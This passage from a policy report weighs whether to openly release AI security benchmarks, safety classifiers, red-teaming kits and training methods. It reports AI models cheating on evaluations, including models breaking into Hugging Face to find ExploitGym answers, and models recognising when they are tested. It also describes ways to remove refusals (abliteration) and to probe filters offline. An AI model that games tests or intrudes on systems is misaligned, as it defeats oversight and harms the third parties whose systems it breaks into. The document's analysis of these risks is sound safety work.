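A tool with several kinds of output should be assigned the risk level of its riskiest output. The AI Cyber Challenge systems write patches but also find flaws, so the case for promoting them depends on their adding little to what attackers could already build. They also work on source code the user already has, whereas HexStrike-AI acts on running systems, which may belong to someone else.

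Cisco's Antares models, which The Next Web describes as open-weight models that hunt for flaws in code, are harder to classify. Cisco tested them on its own benchmark because existing ones had become too easy, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. To decide whether to promote or manage such models, a developer would need to compare them with free tools and earlier open models, including after fine-tuning them to write exploits.

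Reports of flaws also need careful handling, even if the tool that produced them is open. Anthropic privately tells maintainers about the flaws Claude finds and gives them time to publish a fix before it releases the details (Anthropic, 2026). Most security researchers do something similar.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic applied managed access to a whole model, giving selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*. Thinking Machines compares the project to private reporting of a single flaw, because both give defenders a head start before the public release. Thinking Machines suggests that developers also let vetted defenders fine-tune a model without downloading the weights. Defenders could then build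 specialised tools, while the developer could watch for misuse and withdraw access.

But the selected partners are only a small share of the people who need to defend software. Hugging Face co-founder Clem Delangue objected to this kind of selection in July, writing that all defenders need "more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones".

Cost is another limit. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that companies might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on Claude and get reports of little value. Brunson has an interest in saying so, since his company makes a competing free tool, but a small hospital or volunteer project can't afford that much. Managed access to the strongest models therefore works better alongside cheap open tools for everyone else.

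### Whether open defences outpace attackers

Delangue believes open release favours defenders because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because attackers adapt faster than defenders.

Delangue is right that defences are very easy to copy, but so are attackers' tools, and many defenders can't install a patch as soon as they have it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that infrastructure companies often struggle to test patches on their customised equipment, if they can patch it at all.

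Events after the AI Cyber Challenge support Papadatos on this point. The teams found flaws in dozens of software projects within months, but few infrastructure operators agreed to work with them. Operators still benefit when their suppliers use the repaired software, but they may wait a long time for it.

Papadatos objects to dangerous capabilities, so the objection does not apply to publishing proofs, most patches or a simple detector. People disagree most about general models such as GLM-5.2, which can help with all five kinds of output. A developer can publish a proof without releasing the model that wrote it, but anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack can also use it to carry one out.

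## Benchmarks and evaluation software

Claims about what GLM-5.2 and other models can do rest largely on benchmarks. A benchmark of school mathematics problems is harmless, but some recent benchmarks consist of real security flaws, packaged with software that lets an AI agent practise attacking them and find out immediately whether it succeeded.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark can have up to five parts, and its makers can publish some of them and keep the others.

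| Part | What it contains | What a misuser could get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Task descriptions | Questions or instructions | Usually nothing, sometimes a hint about what experts consider dangerous |
| Environment | The software in which the model works | A place to practise attacks or train a model |
| Grader | A program or model that judges each attempt | Instant feedback on whether an attack works |
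| Reference solutions | Correct answers | The answers, which may be hazardous |
| Recorded attempts | Logs of what models did during the test | Working methods, and examples for training another model |

A question-and-answer benchmark needs only questions, answers and a simple grader. A benchmark for AI agents also needs an environment, usually a set of containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run.

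Logs of AI agents' attempts at a benchmark can be more dangerous to release than the benchmark's tasks. *CyberGym* (2025) is a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in 188 software projects, and the agent has to produce an input that triggers a given flaw. In the first tests, some of the agents' inputs triggered other flaws instead. Ten of these were previously unknown, and the inputs also showed that 17 old patches were inadequate. The researchers reported the unknown flaws privately to the software's maintainers. Publishing the logs straight away would have revealed those flaws to attackers.

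### Why evaluations are worth opening

Outsiders often need the test software to make sense of a score, because the score depends on more than the model. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. They ran the test once with the same plain software for every model and once with automatic messages that urged the model to keep going. With the messages, GPT-5.5 built the first components of an attack for 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 8 instead of 16. Outsiders could not tell from a single score how much the messages had changed it, but with the software they can repeat the test without the messages.

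Companies also choose which scores to announce about their own products, and an open benchmark lets other people check those claims. If several companies and governments use the same tests, they can compare models without arguing over each other's methods.

AISI released Inspect, free software for running evaluations, in 2024. A researcher supplies a dataset of tasks, a *solver* that sets out how the model should work on them and with which tools, and a *scorer* that grades the results. Inspect runs the test and saves a log of every attempt. Another laboratory can run the same test on a different model without rewriting it. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers ready-made tests, including *CyberGym*.

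Inspect itself adds very little risk. It connects a model to tools and keeps records, and plenty of free software already does that. The risk comes from the tests people run with it. Generality Labs' *exploitbench-eval*, which adapts ExploitBench for Inspect, won't start until the user changes a setting to acknowledge the risks. The setting may prevent an accident, but it wouldn't stop anyone who wanted to do harm.

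Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, automates tests of how AI models behave in long conversations. The researcher describes a situation in ordinary words, such as an office assistant finding evidence of fraud. An auditor model then plays the users and simulates the tools in a conversation with the model under test. Another model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or flattery. Anthropic published Petri with 111 situation descriptions and tried it on 14 models.

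Someone could use Petri to look for ways to make a closed model misbehave. But the model's developer can run the same search first and retrain it, and people who want a model that never refuses can download one. The bigger drawback is that a developer could train its model on the published scenarios, so that it behaves well in those and no better elsewhere. According to Axios' *Scoop*, frontier models also appear to recognise when someone is testing them, which makes good behaviour in a well-known scenario weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

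### What the ExploitGym team released

Whether to release a benchmark of computer attacks is a harder decision. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., May 2026) measures whether agents can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, which is much harder than the task in CyberGym. An input that crashes a program shows that the program has a flaw, but to take control, an attacker must also work out how the program arranges its memory and get past its defences.

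ExploitGym has 898 tasks, of which 520 involve flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each task, the agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it and a running copy of the program to attack. The agent has two hours to make the program run unauthorized code.

To grade each attempt, the environment stores a random secret value, called a *flag*, where the agent can read it only by taking control in this way. If the agent submits the right value, another AI agent reviews the record to check that the attack used the flaw named in the task. This review lowered the scores considerably. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but only 157 through the intended flaw, and GPT-5.5 captured 210 but only 120 as intended. In most of the other cases, the model had found a more useful flaw nearby. When experts labelled 58 attempts by hand,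 one of the two AI reviewers agreed with them on every attempt and the other on 56.

No other model solved more than 54 tasks. Wang and colleagues had switched off standard defences, such as loading a program at an unpredictable place in memory. When they repeated the solved tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. Scores have risen quickly since then. *When the Model Cheats by Hacking the Exam* (Huang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the top model on the public leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved about a third of the tasks.

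According to Huang, the team published the code under a permissive licence, together with the grader and the data for 869 of the 898 tasks, so anyone can download nearly all the task descriptions and environments.

The team withheld less, partly because exploits are so difficult to write that no complete set of reference solutions exists. For some of the Linux flaws, security researchers had already published working exploits through a Google reward programme, and Wang and colleagues cut each of these down to an input that only triggers the flaw. They also promised not to disclose any new flaws revealed by the tests until a patch was available or 90 days had passed.

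The main safety argument in ExploitGym is that every flaw came from a public source and already had a patch. This is a good argument about marginal risk, since a criminal could find the same flaws in the original databases. It is weaker for unpatched machines, as with the Citrix equipment in 2025, because ExploitGym provides a ready-made test environment that would otherwise take an attacker some effort to build. The attacker would still need a capable model without safeguards. GPT-5.5 solved nothing with OpenAI's standard filters switched on, and the researchers had to join special access programmes to test the models' full abilities.

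### Benchmarks with hazardous answers

A benchmark can do harm in four ways. Its answers can be dangerous, publishing it can spoil it as a test, developers can train models on it, and it can steer research towards a dangerous skill.

Benchmarks in computer security can use flaws that have already been repaired. Biology and chemistry have no such easy option, because a correct answer about how to make a pathogen more infectious stays dangerous. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), released in 2024, therefore uses *proxy questions*, which cover knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind or comes before it. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Experts removed any they considered too sensitive. A model that does well on the proxies probably knows some of the dangerous material too, but someone who reads the questions does not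 learn it.

However, a proxy can mislead. A model may correctly answer questions about the background to a laboratory method and still give useless advice when an experiment fails. A developer may also remove the knowledge that WMDP covers but leave related dangerous knowledge in place, which is a problem for researchers who use WMDP to test methods of removing knowledge from models. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe, especially if the developer had the questions while building it.

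Benchmark makers can test for dangerous knowledge directly by publishing the questions and disguising the answers. *Hashmarks*, a 2023 paper by Paul Bricman, proposes publishing only a *hash* of each correct answer. A hash is a code that is easy to calculate from any text but very hard to turn back into that text. A tester applies the same calculation to the model's answer and checks whether the codes match.

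Hashes protect an answer only if it is hard to guess. Anyone can find the answer to a four-option question by hashing all four options. If the answer is one of a million known chemicals and the makers choose a hash that takes a full second to compute, one processor could still try them all in under 12 days, and a hundred processors could do it in less than three hours. The hash also lets anyone with a guess confirm it, which may be what an attacker needs. Because hashes match only if the wording is identical, the method works for a name or a number but not for a paragraph of laboratory advice.

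Makers who need detailed answers can instead share the benchmark only on request. The non-profit SecureBio and its partners did this with the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. In a 2025 paper, they reported that expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. Such results are useful to governments, and the public can read them without seeing the questions. But, as with managed access to biological models, some legitimate researchers will not get access, so fewer people can check whether the questions are good.

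### When publication spoils the test

Even a harmless benchmark can lose its value once it is public. Developers train language models on large amounts of internet text, and if that text includes the test questions and answers, a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this *contamination*. In 2024 a team from Scale AI wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some models did worse on the new questions than on the old ones, which suggests that they had partly memorised the originals. The strongest models did about as well on both.

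Some benchmark makers put a *canary string*, a unique run of characters, in every file so that developers can find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. This takes almost no effort, but it fails if a developer doesn't look for the string or someone reposts the questions without it.

Randomised tasks are harder to pass with memorised answers. In Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench, the grader runs each submitted attack several times and changes the layout of the program's memory between runs, so an attack that relies on one fixed address fails. In the main test, 429 submissions contained fixed addresses, and none earned credit for using them. Lee and Brumley accept that models may still remember general techniques from published descriptions of the flaws, but they don't regard this as cheating, because human experts do the same.

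The most common remedy is to keep some of the tasks secret. For a 2026 competition in which AI agents attacked software, Berkeley RDI Center's *AgentCTF × AgentXploit* released only some of the tasks for entrants to practise on. Similarly, METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, publishes its methods, its results and some of its tasks in full, but only summarises many other tasks. It also asks people who solve the public tasks not to post unprotected solutions, because these could end up in training data.

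When a test is hidden, outsiders have to trust whoever holds it. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open about OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch AI was keeping a separate set OpenAI had not seen. Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to whoever runs it, so a hidden set becomes slightly more exposed with each use.

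Models may also look for the answers during a test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while searching for solutions to ExploitGym. Axios reported the same month that every model AISI had tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least sometimes. Benchmark makers who hide their answers therefore have to protect them from the model being tested as well as from the people who train it.

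### Benchmarks as training environments

Contamination makes a score misleading, but deliberate training on a benchmark can also make a model better at the skill it measures. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. An agent benchmark supplies the tasks, environment and automatic grader that the developer needs. Lee and Brumley write that benchmarks are "increasingly used as reward sources" for this kind of training.

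The features that make ExploitBench a good test also make it useful for training. It divides an attack into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code, so a model can earn credit for partial progress. A model that is far from a complete exploit would learn little from a test that gave credit only for complete exploits. The grader also gives the same verdict each time it runs the same attack under the same conditions, whereas an AI judge may give different verdicts. Lee and Brumley point out the advantage for training and note that developers can use an identical setup for training and testing.

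SourcePulse's *exploitbench*, a third-party summary of the project's software page, reports that users are asked not to do reinforcement learning on the benchmark. If the summary is correct, the request is somewhat inconsistent with the paper, and nothing in the published files would enforce it.

Recorded attempts are useful for training too. *CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used tasks from hacking contests to train agents to find vulnerabilities. Training on just 486 recorded solutions raised scores by up to 11.6 percentage points on three other benchmarks. A few hundred published records of successful attacks could therefore serve as a training set. Lee and Brumley released the records of all the publicly available models they tested, but not those of Mythos Preview, which took full control on 18 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 was the only public model to take full control, and it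 did so on one flaw, using OpenAI's own coding software.

A developer is the person most likely to misuse a training environment, since a criminal with a particular target has little use for one. Reinforcement learning takes many attempts. In ExploitBench, an attempt by the open-weight model GLM 5.1 cost $6.49 on average, so a thousand attempts at each of the benchmark's 41 flaws would cost about $270,000. A developer with its own hardware would pay less. If the developer then published the weights, criminals could use the improved model without paying for the training.

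An open environment adds less when developers can get similar ones elsewhere. Turing, a supplier to AI developers, advertises more than 50 security tasks for both evaluation and reinforcement learning, and offers to produce 30 more a week. Large developers can buy such tasks or build their own, so withholding ExploitGym would have slowed them very little. It would have made more difference to small developers and to the academics who check the large ones.

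A benchmark's makers could reduce the risk by publishing a sample of tasks and running the rest as a service with a limit on attempts. Measuring a model takes only a few attempts per task (Lee and Brumley used three), far fewer than training one. But the makers would have to pay for the servers, and companies would have to let an outside group test unreleased models. This seems worth the trouble for exploit benchmarks, because their environments can be used to train models to write exploits, a skill that much of a developer's safety policy is meant to contain. The service would be a waste of money for a benchmark of patching or translation.

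### How benchmarks steer research

Researchers like to work on problems where they can show progress, so a popular benchmark can attract effort to the skill it measures. When CyberGym appeared in June 2025, the best systems solved about 20% of the tasks. In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst reports that Mythos Preview had reached 83.1% by April 2026, and urges the industry to move on to harder tests. Nobody can tell how much of this rise the benchmark caused, because models improved at nearly all programming tasks in those months and companies had commercial reasons to make them better at finding bugs.

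Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* argues that scores on ExploitGym, ExploitBench and other tests had already given good reason to expect that frontier models without safeguards could carry out such an attack. Without public benchmarks, mainly the AI companies would have known this. Maintainers can also use the 16 steps of ExploitBench to decide which flaws to fix first, since a flaw that an AI agent can turn into a full exploit is more urgent than one that only crashes the program.

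Benchmark makers can encourage defensive work by scoring it alongside attack. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) covers 25 real systems and tests whether agents can patch flaws as well as exploit them. OpenAI's Codex CLI scored 90% on patching and 32.5% on exploiting, while Claude Code scored 87.5% and 57.5%. A patching score gives developers a reason to improve a skill that mostly helps defenders, although the improvement may carry over to attack.

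A benchmark can also misdirect research if its name suggests that it measures more than it does. In 2024 Ren and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. They gave each of dozens of models a single capability score, based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and checked how closely the models' safety benchmark results correlated with that score. Results on many of the benchmarks correlated closely, including those on well-known tests of truthfulness and moral judgement. Results on tests of bias and of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, mostly did not.

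A company could therefore report progress on some safety benchmarks just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and recommend that makers of new safety benchmarks report how closely scores correlate with general capability. A close correlation weakens the claim that publishing the benchmark will help safety research in particular, but it does not make the benchmark dangerous to publish.

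This kind of link is acceptable in tests of dangerous abilities such as WMDP and ExploitGym, which are meant to show when a more capable model has also become more dangerous. Wang and colleagues warn against treating a higher ExploitGym score as a sign of a better or safer model.

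## Safety filters and tools for studying models

Benchmarks can reveal a model's harmful answers but don't stop them from reaching users, so companies that run models use safety filters, and human moderators deal with what the filters flag. Researchers use other tools to look inside a model or to attack it and find its weaknesses. Developers publish all of these kinds of filters and tools, and most are meant purely for protection.

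### How a safety classifier works

Most filters are *classifiers*, models that sort text or images into acceptable and unacceptable. A company can use one to check both what users send to a chatbot and what the chatbot answers.

Meta released Llama Guard, an early open safety classifier, in 2023. Meta built it by fine-tuning a general model, Llama 2, on 13,997 labelled examples, according to *TRACE* (2026), a paper that compares such classifiers. Llama Guard labels a conversation safe or unsafe and picks the type of harm from a fixed list. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the weakness of this approach is that the classifier never receives the written policy, only examples that people labelled under it, so a company that changes its policy has to retrain it.

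OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, judges each piece of content against a written policy supplied with it, and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A gaming forum could ban posts about cheating and later reword the ban without retraining the model. Because the reasoning takes time and computing power, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

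The 2026 releases are smaller and faster. Mistral's Shieldstral, released in August, has 3 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor. The company using it writes a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" The model produces one number for "yes" and one for "no", and a formula in *Shieldstral* (2026) turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

*score = e^yes ÷ (e^yes + e^no)*

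If the numbers are 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no", the score is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. This is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the filter flags the content. A children's website could lower the threshold to catch more, but it would also get more false alarms. In *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) report that PolicyLM, released in October, has only 1.7 billion parameters and scores several categories at once, quickly enough for live chat.

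### How accurate the classifiers are

Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged items that really break the rule, with *recall*, the share of rule-breaking items that the classifier flags:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

A classifier with 90% precision and 80% recall has an F1 score of about 85%. The scores below come from Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*. ToxicChat consists of real requests to a chatbot, and RTP-LX covers 28 languages.

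| Classifier | Parameters | Rules | F1 on ToxicChat | F1 on RTP-LX prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Fixed list | 51.0% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | Fixed list | 75.6% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 20 billion | Written policy | 79.8% | 83.9% |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | Written policy | 84.1% | 70.3% |

Mistral was testing its own product, Shieldstral, against competitors, but it reported only a tie with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b across all the text tests, at 84.9%. It also warned that disguised or very long text can make Shieldstral less reliable.

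These classifiers do much worse with long policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations with policies of about 16 to 33 rules and asked which rules each conversation broke. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard found the exact set in 38.6% of cases when the rules were independent, 2.0% when some rules had exceptions or conditions, and 0.2% when the policy also used invented concepts. GPT-5.5, a much stronger general model, found it in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% of cases, respectively.

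Requiring an exact match is strict, since a typical conversation broke five to seven rules. When the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the related rules, gpt-oss-safeguard's results rose to 46.5%, 42.3% and 8.0%. A platform with a complicated policy should therefore split it into separate questions, although the extra checks will cost more.

### What small platforms gain from ROOST

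After a filter flags something, someone has to review it, record a decision, handle any appeal and sometimes report a crime. Large platforms have built their own software for this work, but many small ones can't afford to. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that gives such software away. OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed it in February 2025 with $27 million, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

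One of its tools, Osprey, began at Discord. Platforms write rules about behaviour, such as holding back a new account that sends the same link to hundreds of strangers, and Osprey applies them as events happen. Chang's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* recounts that the social network Bluesky adopted it while growing from about 15 million users to 39 million in less than a year. According to ROOST, Osprey handles over 45 million events a day at Bluesky, and Bluesky's first automated rules led to more than 100,000 enforcement actions a day.

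ROOST's other main tool, Coop, lets moderators review flagged content and report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. Platforms can find known images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints, but they need a classifier to find new ones. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that small organisations have struggled to get either.

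In November 2026 OpenAI began offering a free classifier for new abuse images, which Coop users can connect to. OpenAI has not released the weights. It runs the classifier as a service for approved organisations, which must be able to review and report flagged images. ROOST attributes this condition to the sensitivity of the material. Another reason for caution is that someone could use a downloaded copy to search for abuse images instead of removing them.

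Publishing test results lets outsiders find serious faults in a classifier that is too sensitive to release. OpenAI published its results, and Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that its classifier caught about 61% of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 85% to 90% for the other groups. Other providers publish no comparable figures, so outsiders can't tell whether their classifiers do better.

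### Tools for looking inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its answers. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), François, Péran and colleagues expect open tools for this work to bring significant long-term benefits. Their example is Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024 for its open-weight Gemma 2 models.

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, 2,304 of them in the smallest Gemma 2 model. The numbers mean little individually. DeepMind's Gemma Scope contains hundreds of *sparse autoencoders*, small networks trained to reconstruct these lists as accurately as possible by combining a few *features* chosen from thousands. Researchers look at which texts activate a feature and may find that it responds to, for example, legal language or flattery.

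Training the autoencoders took about 15% of the compute used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, more than most universities could spare. With the finished tools, outsiders could test how well the method worked. In 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues tried it on 113 classification tasks and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. DeepMind's own researchers were also disappointed when they used it to detect harmful requests. These results are useful to anyone who was planning to build a safeguard on the method.

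Interpretability research can also help people remove safeguards. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that refusals depended largely on a single pattern in the models' internal numbers. The finding helped explain why refusal training is so fragile, but it also led to abliteration, a method of removing refusals by suppressing that pattern. The added risk was modest because fine-tuning could already remove refusals. Gemma Scope also adds little risk, since anyone who can use it already has the weights of the model it describes.

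### Kits that generate attacks

The tools garak and PyRIT automate model testing, as Inspect and Petri do, but they concentrate on attacks. NVIDIA's garak sends a model many known types of hostile prompt and checks the replies for signs of failure. Microsoft's PyRIT can use one model to write new attacks over several turns and another to score the replies. Microsoft reported in 2024 that its testers had used PyRIT to generate several thousand malicious prompts and score the answers in hours instead of weeks.

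These kits can save attackers time too, because they produce both a score and a list of the prompts that worked. François and colleagues answer this kind of objection by quoting CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which says most security experts think open security tools help defenders more than they help adversaries, who often get such tools anyway.

That experience comes from ordinary software, which its makers can usually patch. A small company that runs a chatbot often can't retrain the model, but it can add a filter or stop the chatbot from reaching customer records. Attackers don't need a kit for open-weight models, and the provider of a closed model may notice thousands of hostile prompts from one account. The main danger is a new attack that becomes public before providers have time to respond.

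### Whether a filter should be secret

People who want to get past a published filter can practise on their own copy. The classic argument for publishing defences anyway comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) applies this principle to argue that AI models that look for weaknesses in ciphers should be open for anyone to inspect.

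The principle works for ciphers because the secret is in the key, which users can replace at any time. Similarly, anyone can read Osprey's code, but each platform can keep its own rules private and change them after an attack.

A classifier's weights largely determine what it flags, so anyone with a copy can test in private what gets past it. Suppose a filter misses 5% of an attacker's attempts, and the service bans an account after five blocked requests. The attacker has about a 23% chance of getting something through before the ban (1 − 0.95^5), and the company has a record of the attempts. With a copy of the filter, the attacker can keep trying until something works and only then use the service.

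A filter also can't give the same assurance as a good cipher. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that for some models no efficient filter can reliably pick out harmful prompts.

Keeping a filter secret doesn't stop attackers from probing it through the service, and it means fewer outsiders can look for its faults. Whether to publish a filter should depend on how much harm a single miss could do. A forum can publish its spam filter, because moderators can delete the spam that gets through. A company that blocks instructions for biological weapons can't undo a miss, so it should keep at least one layer of its filters private, even if it publishes its methods and test results.

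### A filter can also be a general model

Many classifiers are general language models with some extra training. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger classifier scored 80.9% on a test of knowledge in 14 languages, while the general model it came from, gpt-oss-120b, scored 81.3%. OpenAI doesn't recommend using the classifier as a chatbot but acknowledges that people can.

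As with a fine-tuned medical model, the risk added by releasing a safety classifier depends on the model it was built on. OpenAI's classifier added little risk because it was built on gpt-oss, which was already public, and OpenAI used no extra biology or cybersecurity data to train it.

A classifier that can apply any written policy can also apply a repressive one. A government could use gpt-oss-safeguard to flag criticism of officials. It could already use gpt-oss for this, but gpt-oss-safeguard's extra training raised accuracy from 32.5% to 46.3% in OpenAI's test of several policies at once. This is a real drawback of the release, though it probably adds little to what censors can do, since they managed before with much cruder tools.

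### Who the filters protect

External filters work only if the person running the model wants them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that filters can be very valuable to release alongside open weights but are "trivial" for users to disable. A bank that runs GLM-5.2 can add Shieldstral to protect its customers, but a criminal who runs the same model will leave it out. A developer therefore can't count an external filter as a reason to release a dangerous model. Protection against users who would disable a filter has to be in the weights, which is the aim of tamper-resistant training.

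Users who are willing to run safety filters still need access to them. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that organisations running open-weight models may have to supply protections that the provider of a closed model would handle. The two companies also advise checking a model file's cryptographic signature to confirm that nobody has altered it. Filters need the same check, because a company might not notice that someone had altered its filter to let certain content through.

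### Which tools are low-risk

The moderation tools Osprey and Coop are low-risk because they contain no powerful model and platforms can keep their own rules private. Interpretability tools such as Gemma Scope are low-risk if the model they describe is already public. The safety classifiers Llama Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral are also low-risk, since people could already download the general models they are built on. A company can safely rely on a public classifier alone only where it can tolerate some misses.

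The case for releasing garak and PyRIT openly is good, but it depends more on how people maintain them. Contributors should report a new attack to the affected developers and give them time to respond before adding it to either tool. OpenAI's abuse-image classifier should stay under managed access, but its test results should be public.

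## Architectures and training methods

Publishing a training method is usually safer than publishing a model's weights, because anyone who wants to misuse the method must first train a model. But weights spread the abilities of one model, whereas a good method can improve every model that people train afterwards, including those from developers who take few precautions.

### What a method leaves undone

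In 2017 Google researchers published a paper on the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models. Someone who reads the paper still has to collect data, write and debug code, and pay for computing to build a language model. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler used, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million.

Publication also lets other researchers find mistakes. In 2020 OpenAI published rules for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. DeepMind researchers revisited the question in 2022 and found that the rules made models too big. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and outperformed a DeepMind model with 280 billion that had used about the same compute. The correction also helped later developers train more capable models for the same money.

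Outsiders can look for dangerous practices too. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) describes how her employer, METR, investigated risks at AI companies by sending them a fixed list of questions. Each question needed an obvious link to a known risk, so METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. If all research were public and only the weights stayed secure, scientists at rival companies could spot a problem nobody had thought to ask about.

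### How one method improves many models

If a researcher publishes a technique that halves the compute needed for training, every developer can use it, whether or not they test their models for dangerous abilities. The formula for net added harm is hard to apply to such a technique because the harm would come from models that don't exist yet.

The optimiser Muon, a procedure for adjusting the weights, is a recent example. Keller Jordan and collaborators published it in late 2024, and by July 2025 Moonshot had used an adapted version to train Kimi K2, a large open-weight model. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, puts the gain from Muon at about twofold.

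In a 2017 paper on openness in AI development, Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, and he favoured openness about safety techniques. But he warned that sharing scientific results and code could tighten the competition to build advanced AI. A developer with rivals close behind may lose its place if it delays a model for safety work. However, he also thought openness made it less likely that one small group would control the technology.

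### How fast compute requirements fall

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models, and assumed that the score depends on compute and on the quality of the training recipe:

*capability = k × ln(training compute) + b*

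*k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the recipe. Models in the same family share a recipe, so *k* can be estimated by comparing models of different sizes within a family. Across three families of Meta's Llama, *k* averaged 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same score each year with about one-sixth of the compute needed the year before (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6).

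The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got an annual gain of between fourfold and twentyfold, depending on which Llama family they used for *k*, and their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The recipe also includes the training data, which a paper about a method does not provide, so published ideas account for only part of the sixfold gain.

Even so, a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated quickly under any of the central estimates. The table gives the compute needed to match a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today. The threefold figure is an older estimate. Ho and colleagues found the ninefold figure when they tracked the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable ones.

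| Annual reduction | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Ninefold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^22 |

At the sixfold rate, the cost of the training run falls from about $7 million to about $200,000 in two years. A law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would then miss new models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover.

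In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

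Anthropic has changed its advice to lawmakers as a result. It used to support a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ FLOPs"). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect the company more than most developers, because it believes it trains models more efficiently. But a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress at the sixfold rate.

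### How DeepSeek's method spread

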